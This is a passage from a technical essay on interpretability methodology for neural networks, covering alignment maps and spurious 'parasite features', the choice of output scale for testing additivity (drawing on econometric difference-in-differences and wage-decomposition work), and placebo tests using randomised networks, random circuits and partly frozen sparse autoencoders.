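The network then continues from $h'$. If the two prompts differ in who gives the drink, the swap should flip the answer to the base prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation trained to maximize this accuracy.

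Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Every layer's activation retains all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
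4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Such a map can work roughly like a lookup table. The activation identifies the prompt, so $\phi$ can handle each prompt separately and make each swap produce an activation that leads to the required answer. The algorithm's logic is then in $\phi$, and the network only has to be able to output the answer.

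This proves that a map exists, though it may be impossible to learn from data. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained flexible non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On the indirect-object task, these maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also fit the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Both results go beyond the theorem, since these networks violate its fifth assumption.

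The choice of map can also change a conclusion about where a network computes something. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, rotations fitted the algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, while non-linear maps fitted it nearly perfectly in every layer. A researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that the relevant variables are available only in the early layers.

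Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps makes the question answerable, because a linear map can fail to fit. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, and were nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they can't formalize the intuition. Like the parallel trends assumption in difference-in-differences, the restriction lets the data identify an answer, but a good fit under the restriction can't confirm that it is true.

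### Spurious fits with linear maps

Linear maps can also fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule that no competent English model follows, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is", "the woman are").

Take an activation with two numbers. The number $d$ is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network reads it. The number $s$ controls the verb, which is plural when $s$ is positive. Every subject is singular, so $s=-1$ throughout. Now define new coordinates by an invertible linear map:

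$$z_1=d,\qquad z_2=s-2d$$

For "the man", $z_1=-1$ and $z_2=1$. Swapping in the value of $z_1$ from "the woman" gives $z_1=1$ while $z_2$ stays at 1. Converting back gives $s=z_2+2z_1=3$, and the network outputs a plural verb. Gender now appears to control the verb, but this effect comes entirely from how $z_2$ is defined. A rotation is more limited because it can't amplify a change. After a 45-degree rotation, the same swap would move $s$ only from −1 to 0, the boundary between singular and plural.

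Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such "parasite features" exist for linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, and swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb on held-out sentences. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

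Their second case is more worrying, because a researcher might well propose the algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of such sums right, but researchers could not find a carry variable in it using rotations. Using slightly more flexible maps, they found a variable that behaved like a carry when swapped, correctly changing the answer from 91 to 81. But ablating the two-dimensional plane that contained this variable left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when random planes were ablated. The same type of map could also make the variable change the answer by amounts other than ten, although a carry from the units always adds exactly ten.

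Plotting the outputs across the plane showed another warning sign, which was that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the same type of map was fitted to subject-verb agreement, where a real connection exists, the two corresponding directions could line up.

None of these checks is conclusive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that self-repair could also explain the small drop in accuracy. They also define a parasite feature as a link between two "causally independent" directions, but admit that such independence is hard to define in a deep network.

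### What a map has to predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues think a researcher can learn from even a contrived map how to control the network in terms of the algorithm, so it is fair to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they don't think every implementation explains something. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map.

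Sutter, Minder and colleagues, who proved the theorem, supply evidence for this reply. When they trained a non-linear map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names, its accuracy was low. The 100% figure came from new test prompts that used names from the training prompts. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on unusual versions of a task, where other methods of prediction could fail.

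On this view, linearity is a rule of thumb. Later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract, so linear maps are a sensible way to look for variables that the network itself uses. Geiger and colleagues expect that some networks and tasks will require other kinds of map. They remark that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained model, but this is weak support for linear maps because most of the searches they describe assumed linearity.

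Prediction rules out some spurious fits more easily than others. The gender rule fails immediately because it predicts "the woman are", which the unmodified model doesn't write. The carry algorithm is harder to reject because it gives the right answer to every sum, and the model almost always does too. Its predictions differ from the model's behaviour only under further interventions. If the model used the variable found with the map, removing that variable should have caused errors in sums that need a carry, unless another part of the network took over.

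## Choosing the scale on which effects should add

Whether effects add depends on the scale on which researchers measure the output. The effects of two components can add exactly on one scale and interact strongly on another, even though the network's computation is the same.

Suppose a model chooses only between "Mary" and "John", the logit difference $d$ starts at 0, and two components each add 2 to it. The probability of "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

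| Scale | Neither component | One | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Odds of "Mary" | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | +40.8 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |

One component alone raises the probability by 0.381, but the other then adds only 0.101, because a probability can't exceed 1. Adding both separate gains to the starting probability would give 1.262. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the components back each other up, although neither responds to the other.

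The interaction also depends on the starting point. If the logit difference starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.018, 0.119 and 0.500, and the interaction is +0.280, so the same two components now seem to reinforce each other.

Some interactions remain under any increasing rescaling of the output, because such a rescaling can change the size of an effect but not its direction. If restoring a head raises the output when the rest of the network is corrupted and lowers it when the rest is clean, no increasing rescaling can make the two effects equal. Head 9.6 shows this pattern in its average effects (+1.085 and −0.473), although individual pairs of prompts may not.

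### When additivity holds on every scale

Economists face the same problem with parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the assumption holds for every strictly monotonic transformation of the outcome. It does so exactly when the whole distribution of untreated outcomes moves in parallel:

$$F_{\text{treated, after}}(y)-F_{\text{treated, before}}(y)=F_{\text{comparison, after}}(y)-F_{\text{comparison, before}}(y)\quad\text{for all } y$$

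Here $F(y)$ is the share of a group whose untreated outcome is $y$ or less. If the outcome is a wage, the share earning at most \$10 must change by the same number of percentage points in both groups, and the same must hold at every other wage. This condition is sufficient because the distribution determines the average on any scale. It is also necessary because, if the shares at or below $y$ changed by different amounts, adding a jump to the scale at $y$ would alter the difference between the groups' changes in average outcome.

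Roth and Sant'Anna show that only three situations satisfy this: treatment is as good as random, the distributions don't change over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. In the first two, a single comparison would be enough, without difference-in-differences. In a mixture, younger workers' earnings might change over time but be the same in both groups, while older workers' earnings differ between the groups but never change. The mixture is impossible if outcomes are normally distributed in every cell.

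The condition is testable because it predicts an unobserved distribution, and that distribution can be impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna compared American states that raised their minimum wage with states that didn't. For 2007 to 2015, the condition implied that without the increase, a negative number of workers would have earned about \$5 to \$7 an hour, and they could reject the condition (p < 0.001). They couldn't reject it when they started from 2010 (p = 0.29), but they warn that this doesn't show that the choice of scale doesn't matter.

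The same algebra applies to the four cells of a patching experiment, with prompts in place of people. For a single pair of prompts, the effects add on every scale only if $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{00}$ are the same two numbers as $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$, in some order. That happens only if either the component or the rest of the network has no effect. So whenever both have an effect on a given pair, they interact on some scale, and a claim that their effects add is incomplete until the researcher names the scale.

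### Additive and multiplicative interaction

Epidemiologists have long distinguished between interaction in differences and interaction in ratios. Suppose the risk of a disease is 1% for people with neither of two exposures, 3% with only exposure A, 5% with only exposure B and 10% with both. If the differences added, the joint risk would be 7% (1% + 2% + 4%). The actual risk is higher, so the additive interaction is positive. If the ratios multiplied, the joint risk would be 15% (1% × 3 × 5). The actual risk is lower, so the multiplicative interaction is negative.

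The two scales also lead to different decisions. Removing exposure A prevents 5 cases per 100 people who have B, but only 2 per 100 who don't. A health department that wants to prevent the most cases should start with the people who have B. Ranking the groups by risk ratio would put the people without B first, because A triples their risk but only doubles the risk of people with B. The number of cases prevented per 100 people is a difference in risk, so the additive scale is the right one for this decision.

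A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers. Additivity on that scale therefore means no multiplicative interaction in the odds, so each component multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the other components. In the opening example, each component multiplies the odds of "Mary" by about 7.4.

Even after the scale is chosen, an interaction can mean two different things. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) distinguishes effect modification, which is a difference in effects between groups that happen to differ in some factor, from causal interaction, which is how much changing that factor would change the effect. One of its examples is whether social capital protected Chinese counties during the Great Famine. Counties with more social capital may have differed in other ways, so the ordinary parallel trends assumption identifies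 only effect modification. In a neural network, an attention head may matter more on prompts where a second head is active, but those prompts may also differ in other ways. To measure the causal interaction, one can compare the first head's effect on the same prompts with and without the second head ablated.

### Workers and firms

Labour economists have spent more than a decade testing an additive decomposition of their own. The model, which Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced in 1999, splits the wage of worker $i$ in year $t$ as follows:

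$$\log(\text{wage}_{it})=\alpha_i+\psi_{j(i,t)}+X_{it}\beta+\varepsilon_{it}$$

The worker's component $\alpha_i$ is the same in every job, and the firm's component $\psi_j$ is the same for everyone at firm $j$. $X_{it}$ holds characteristics such as experience, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The logarithm is part of the claim, because effects that add in logs interact in dollars. For example, a firm that pays 20% more than another pays an extra \$4 an hour to someone who would otherwise earn \$20, and an extra \$8 to someone who would otherwise earn \$40.

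Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain that people who change jobs make it possible to tell the worker and firm components apart. Card, Heining and Kline (2013) also used job changers to test additivity in German records. Under additivity, a move from a low-paying firm to a high-paying one should raise the log wage by as much as the reverse move lowers it, and the gains and losses were roughly equal in size. They also sorted workers and firms into ten groups each by their estimated components and averaged the residuals in each of the 100 cells. A large average among, say, high-wage workers at high-wage firms would have suggested an interaction, but the averages were mostly small. Giving every worker–firm pair its own component improved the fit only a little.

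Economists still rely on these checks. *TWICE* (2026) treats the symmetry of wage changes from moves up and down as support for additivity. But symmetry is only a small part of what additivity requires. Kline (2024) points out in *Firm Wage Effects* that the expected wage changes must sum to zero around any loop of firms, such as a move from firm 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. In data from the Italian region of Veneto, additivity imposes 76,485 such restrictions.

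Kline tested the additive model's predictions of wage changes on routes between firms, using routes that belong to a loop and had at least two movers. The squared gaps between the average wage changes and the predictions summed to 361, of which noise would account for 208. The remaining 153 is about 16% of the estimated true variation in wage changes (979), so the model captures about 84% of it. The model captured 72% to 74% when Kline included routes with a single mover, which required guessing the amount of noise from other routes.

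Averaging over workers who make the same move between firms can hide differences between them. *Paired movers* (Sorkin and Warwar, 2026) therefore compares pairs of workers who both moved from firm A to firm B. Under additivity, the firm's component cancels out of the gap between their log wages, so the gap at A should predict the gap at B one for one. The slope was 0.73 in Brazil and 0.78 in Italy, compared with 0.96 for pairs who stayed at one firm. If workers don't choose firms for the match, these slopes imply that the variance of worker–firm match effects is about 40% of the variance of firm effects. Workers in such pairs are only 5% of movers and tend to work at large firms, so the violation may be larger or smaller for other movers.

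Sorkin and Warwar also found that the older checks had little power. They simulated a labour market with large match effects, in which workers accepted jobs partly because of the match. A standard mover check compares actual wage changes with changes in the firm component, and a slope of 1 counts as a pass. The slope was 0.99 for all movers but only 0.57 for workers who moved directly between jobs. Direct moves brought larger gains in both wages and firm components than moves through unemployment, and this difference pushed the pooled slope towards 1. In short panels with this kind of job choice, the comparison of fit also understated match effects by almost a factor of ten. Borovičková and Shimer prove in *Assortative Matching and Wages* that standard approaches fail to detect selective job acceptance in their model.

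### Heads and prompts

In a network, prompts can take the place of workers and ablated heads the place of firms. The additive model for the output on prompt $p$ with head $h$ ablated is

$$y_{ph}=\alpha_p+\psi_h$$

where $\alpha_p$ reflects how easy the prompt is. This assumption differs from additivity between heads. It says that ablating a given head has the same effect on every prompt, so that its average effect describes each of them.

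A researcher can fill in the whole table by running every prompt with each head ablated in turn. The residual in each cell is $y_{ph}$ minus the prompt's average, minus the head's average, plus the overall average. Averaging the residuals by template or by difficulty corresponds to the check by cell. The paired check also applies, and it requires the gap between two prompts to be the same whichever head is ablated. Because every prompt is paired with every head and rerunning a cell gives the same number, selection and noise can't hide a violation as they can with wages.

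The indirect-object task fails this test on the logit-difference scale. Under additivity, a head's effect would not vary between prompts, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for most heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was larger than its average. The choice of scale can cause part of such a failure. If ablating a head removed a tenth of every prompt's logit difference, its effect would vary between prompts when measured in logits but would be constant when measured as a change in the logarithm of the logit difference, wherever that difference is positive.

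### What each output measure hides

| Output measure | What it hides |
| --- | --- |
| Logit of the right answer | Whether every other logit moved by the same amount, which would leave all probabilities unchanged |
| Logit difference from a chosen wrong answer | Any third answer |
| Margin over the strongest rival | Which token is the rival, and whether it changed |
| Probability of the right answer | Large changes in the logits when the probability is near 0 or 1 |
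| Loss (minus the log probability of the right answer) | Changes on prompts where the model is already confident and right |
| Accuracy | Everything short of a change in the top answer |

The entries for probability and loss follow from their slopes with respect to the logit. If the right answer has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit raises the probability by $p(1-p)$ times that increase and lowers the loss by $1-p$ times that increase. At $p=0.98$ both factors are about 0.02. At $p=0.02$ the factor for probability is still about 0.02, but the factor for loss is 0.98. A few prompts on which the model fails badly can therefore dominate an average loss.

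The raw logit is the riskiest choice for measuring damage. *Through the Looking Glass* compares the drop in it with the drop in the margin as more and more components are removed:

| Model | Opposite directions, typical | Opposite directions, worst | Times the raw drop shrank as removals increased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5% | 17% | 0 |
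| New model with GPT-2 small's architecture | 3% | 17% | 0 |

The drop in the margin never shrank in any of the four models. The first and last models have nearly the same architecture, so a researcher can't tell from that alone whether raw logits are safe to use. Log probability is as safe as the margin here, because adding a constant to every logit changes neither.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the margin to measure how ablations affect an image classifier. The margin is less suitable for testing additivity because the strongest rival can change from one ablation to the next, which can create interactions. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5 and two rivals have logits of 3. Removing one component raises the first rival to 4, and removing another raises the second rival to 4. Either removal alone cuts the margin from 2 to 1,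 and so does removing both, so the effects add on every logit but not on the margin. Using the logit difference from a fixed rival avoids this problem.

Accuracy can miss an effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that ablating the S-Inhibition Heads in the open model OLMoE narrowed the margin on the indirect-object task but left the top answer almost unchanged. The paper recommends reporting changes in both accuracy and the logit difference, and ideally in the whole output distribution.

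The measure that Gong and colleagues use to find backup heads covers the whole distribution and doesn't require specifying a right answer. Its weights are the same in both conditions, so they can't cause a change in the score. But the measure records only the size of an effect, not its direction, so a head that pushed against the right answer before an ablation and equally hard towards it afterwards could score zero.

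### Letting the question decide

For a question about mechanism, we can argue for the logit difference without relying on the results. Once the final normalisation is fixed, the readout is linear, so direct contributions add on this scale by construction. Roth and Sant'Anna recommend the same kind of argument to economists. In their example, a theory in which output is a product of powers of its inputs may imply parallel trends in logs but not in levels.

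Probabilities or error rates are the right scale for questions about what users will see. If removing a component lowers the logit difference from 8 to 4, the probability of the right answer falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, while errors become about 54 times as common. The change hardly matters for an occasional user, but it matters a great deal if each error has serious consequences.

If researchers choose a scale because effects add on it, a test of additivity on that scale can hardly fail. For example, on one pair of prompts, two components might each raise the output whether or not the other is present. If we relabel the four outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 from lowest to highest, or 0, 1, 1 and 2 if the middle two tie, the effects add exactly, whatever the original numbers were. The new scale may also have nothing to do with the researchers' question.

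More prompts don't help a researcher choose a scale if they all start from similar logit differences. Suppose the two components from the opening example are tested only on prompts where the logit difference starts at −2. The probabilities are 0.119, 0.500 and 0.881, so the effects add exactly in probability as well as in logits. A researcher who chose probability would predict a probability of 1.262 for prompts that start at 0. Roth and Sant'Anna make a similar point about trends before treatment: several scales can pass that check, and at least one of them may still fail afterwards. Prompts with different starting points can separate the scales, and comparing the scales takes no extra forward passes if the researcher has saved the logits.

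## Running placebo tests

A decomposition can be misleading even if effects add on a suitable scale. The method might give almost any component a high score, or find the same structure in a network that has learned nothing. To check, researchers can repeat the analysis in a setting where the claimed effect should be absent.

### What makes a placebo informative

Workers who use a computer on the job tend to earn more than those who don't. Computers may raise pay, or they may be more common in jobs that already pay well. In 1997, DiNardo and Pischke ran the same analysis with pencils and found that people who used a pencil at work also earned more. Since pencils are unlikely to raise anyone's pay, this made it doubtful that the computer result was causal.

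Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe explain in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* that a placebo test is informative only if it is more likely to show an effect when the study's assumptions are wrong than when they are right. This usually requires that the treatment have no effect in the placebo analysis and that the suspected bias still be present there. Pencil use probably meets the first condition. It meets the second if whatever leads well-paid workers to use computers also leads them to use pencils.

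Many pencil users also use computers, so if computers raise wages, pencil users will earn more on average even without any bias. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for the real treatment when testing a placebo treatment.

Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1998/99 wave of the same survey and found that the pencil effect had disappeared but the computer effect had not. This is some evidence that computers have a real effect. But pencils may also have stopped being a marker of well-paid jobs, in which case the pencil estimate no longer shares the bias and the test can no longer detect it.

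### Changing the outcome, the treatment or the population

Eggers and colleagues classify placebo tests into three types, according to which part of the original analysis the researcher changes. They illustrate all three with Peisakhin and Rozenas's study of Ukraine's 2014 election. Precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so even without the broadcasts.

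| What changes | In the Ukrainian study | In a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | The share of Russian speakers in the precinct, which the broadcasts could not have changed | Performance on an unrelated task |
| Treatment | Reception of Russian sports channels | A random direction, a random circuit or a matched feature |
| Population | Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not rely on the broadcast signal | A randomised network, or prompts that lack the structure in question |

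The two conditions for an informative placebo also apply to networks. Suppose ablating a Name Mover also makes GPT-2 small worse at an apparently unrelated task. The ablation may be doing general damage, or the head may also contribute to that task. Eggers and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of American gun law and murders in Mexico. The study used suicides as a placebo outcome, but gun law could affect suicides too.

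Changing the prompts is often the easiest placebo test to run. *Every Component Is a Lookup* used control prompts without a repeated name, which showed that the first layer's large contributions were not specific to the task.

Patching also has a simple placebo. The researcher takes the new activation from a prompt with the same names in the same roles but a different place and object, instead of from a prompt with a different answer. If the logit difference drops almost as much as before, most of the original effect came from disturbing the network rather than from changing the information about the names.

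### Ranking a score among scores from random networks

Researchers who have many placebos can use them to calculate a p-value. In 1916, support for Woodrow Wilson fell more sharply in New Jersey's beach counties than in its other counties. Achen and Bartels attributed this to a series of shark attacks and reported a p-value of 0.01, assuming that chance shifts in different counties were independent. Fowler and Hall made the same comparison between coastal and other counties for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. The estimated gap was larger than New Jersey's in 32% of them, which gives a p-value of 0.32.

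*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a placebo test for neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis they ran did not correct for the number of places tested, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

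In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated pipeline rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings" across a range of model sizes and ways of randomising the weights.

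To run the proposed test, a researcher creates $B$ randomised networks with the same architecture and applies the whole method to each one. If $T_{\text{real}}$ is the score from the trained network and $T_b$ is the score from random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

If the trained network's score came from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so the p-value can never be zero. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with twenty random networks and 0.0099 with a hundred.

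Testing many layers requires more random networks. With twelve layers and a standard correction for multiple tests, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which is impossible to reach with fewer than 239 random networks.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. In BERT, a language model from 2018, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised networks only at the middle layers.

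Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings, and a good deal of it remains after passing through random layers. Random weights don't remove the input, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add to it. These results therefore don't show that the other layers lack information about parts of speech.

The third task shows this more directly. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the figure fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. But someone who looked only at the trained model's score would credit its layers with geographic information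 that was largely present in the embeddings.

Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's gives the contribution of training only if the placebo and the real analysis are equally biased. Eggers and colleagues point out that this subtraction is a difference-in-differences, and that it needs a stronger assumption than the placebo test does. The test only requires the placebo to have some bias whenever the real analysis does. In the geography example, the subtraction could overstate the contribution of training, because the random layers destroyed some of the information in the embeddings. Comparing the final layers with the embeddings themselves would show a smaller gain.

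### When random weights are too easy to beat

*Dead Salmons* calls removing these false findings "a low bar". Training changes almost everything about a network, so scoring better than a random network shows only that training affected the score. GPT-2 small with random weights, for example, has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so almost any circuit from the trained model, even a wrong one, would look good by comparison. Faithfulness would also be nearly meaningless in the random network, because computing it would mean dividing by a logit difference close to zero.

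*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives that randomise less. They answer different questions:

| What the researcher randomises | What beating it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| All weights | Training affected the score |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of the network | The result depends on what that block learned |
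| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | The result depends on particular neurons or coordinates |
| The labels that a probe learns to predict | The probe does better than one fitted to noise |
| Nothing, but using a checkpoint from earlier in training | The result depends on later training |

The placebo has to suit the method. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so rotating the activations leaves its accuracy unchanged. Rotation can therefore test a claim that a concept has its own neuron, but not a claim about a direction. For the indirect-object task, a checkpoint from just before the model learned it would be a demanding comparison, because that checkpoint already has most of the final model's general ability in English.

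The choice also depends on how much computing each test needs. Shuffling labels or rotating saved activations takes little. But if the method includes training a sparse autoencoder, the researcher has to train a new one for every random network. The autoencoders in the second study described below took about 12 hours each on one processor. Training twenty of that size, the number needed for a p-value below 0.05 in a single test, would take about 240 hours.

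### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A stricter test compares a circuit with random circuits from the same trained network, which rules out training in general as an explanation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did this for six published circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had a chosen number of connections.

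The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network.

The results were less clear when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. Knocking out the published circuit did not always do more damage than knocking out a random one. For the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, replacing everything with corrupted values did less damage than replacing only the circuit. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern among the heads of GPT-2 small. Knockout damage on its own is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

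Shi and colleagues also used placebos to look for unnecessary connections. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one connection from that path, and recorded how much the output changed. If a connection belongs in the circuit, removing it should change the output more than removing a placebo connection does. Many of the circuits' connections failed this test. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

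Two of the six circuits came from compiled programs, so their correct structure was known, and they behaved as expected in the main tests. Such positive controls are as important as placebos, because if a test had failed on the compiled circuits, there would have been little reason to trust its results on the other four.

### Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder

For sparse autoencoders, a researcher can keep the trained language model and randomise part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

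When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, but one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

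For real activations nobody knows the true features, so the researchers used three partly random autoencoders as placebos:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can move each one only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights determining which inputs activate each feature. It learns only the thresholds and the directions.

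They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each. Their measures included how well each autoencoder reconstructs activations and how well it can be used to edit facts. For example, replacing some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should change the predicted country to Japan but leave the predicted language as French.

| Autoencoder | Variation reconstructed | Editing score |
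| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different types of autoencoder, and the editing scores cover several levels of sparsity.)

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but the closest matches in this table come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal. Both scores fell substantially when the directions were fully random, so both measures detect some of what training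 contributes.

To score interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. These predictions had an accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen autoencoder and 0.90 for the trained one. But the encoder determines when a feature is active, and this baseline's encoder was fully trained, so freezing the decoder doesn't test the part that the score depends on. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where random guessing would give 0.5.

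Detecting a concept from a single feature also depends on the encoder, and here the random baseline held up better. Accuracy was 0.70 for the trained autoencoder and 0.65 for the frozen encoder, where guessing would again give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues plausibly suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. This is the strongest part of their case, because it shows that choosing the best feature from a huge dictionary produces good results even when the encoder, which most directly determines the feature's activity, was never trained.

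They present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as evidence that the autoencoders are useless. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports this narrower reading. It found that scores on two measures in a popular benchmark got worse during training at some settings, so an untrained autoencoder would score better than a trained one. Another, probe-based measure separated different types of autoencoder well throughout training. Placebos can therefore help researchers decide which measures to keep.

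### Matched features and rejected nulls

A random direction is often an easy comparison because it differs from a learned feature in many ways. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tests the common practice of naming a feature after whatever appears most often when it is active, using both easy comparisons and closely matched ones.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as frequent as usual. They also made four nulls for each layer: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a feature, and a feature almost never active. All 16 nulls failed, so the criterion seemed to work.

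The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and tested whether each one affected the prediction of its own token. They subtracted each feature from the residual stream and measured how much the loss rose where the token came next ($a$) and how much it rose elsewhere ($b$). They divided the difference $a-b$ by its standard error to get a score $S$, and counted a label as supported if $S$ was above 1.96 and $a$ was positive. For comparison, they used other features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

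Of the 405 features they could test this way, 45% passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity, so the labels clearly carry information. But more than half of the features that met the enrichment criterion failed the ablation test, even though the criterion had rejected every null.

The 0.5% may make the controls look even less relevant than they are. If $S$ is roughly normal, a feature with no effect would have $S$ above 1.96 about 2.5% of the time by chance. The matched controls had labels of their own, so removing them may have harmed predictions elsewhere and pushed $S$ below zero. They are a fair comparison for testing whether an effect is specific to one token, but they don't measure how often an inert feature passes the test.

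The other 55% of labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the ablation test may miss real effects. To check how often it does, the researchers applied it to directions calculated from the gradient to affect the chosen token. On the larger Pythia model, ablating these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the researchers couldn't validate the test there. On the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions and supported 40% of the labelled features. If it detects features as reliably as it detects these directions, about 44% of the labels are right in this sense. Real features are probably harder to detect, so the true share may be higher. The researchers also tried activating features where they were normally silent, which supported 65% of the labels.

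The same paper gives an example of a score that no placebo of a certain kind could change. Suppose a researcher proposes a linear map $W$ from the activations of one network to those of another, and supports it with a similarity score called linear CKA. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' activations on the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, the score is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

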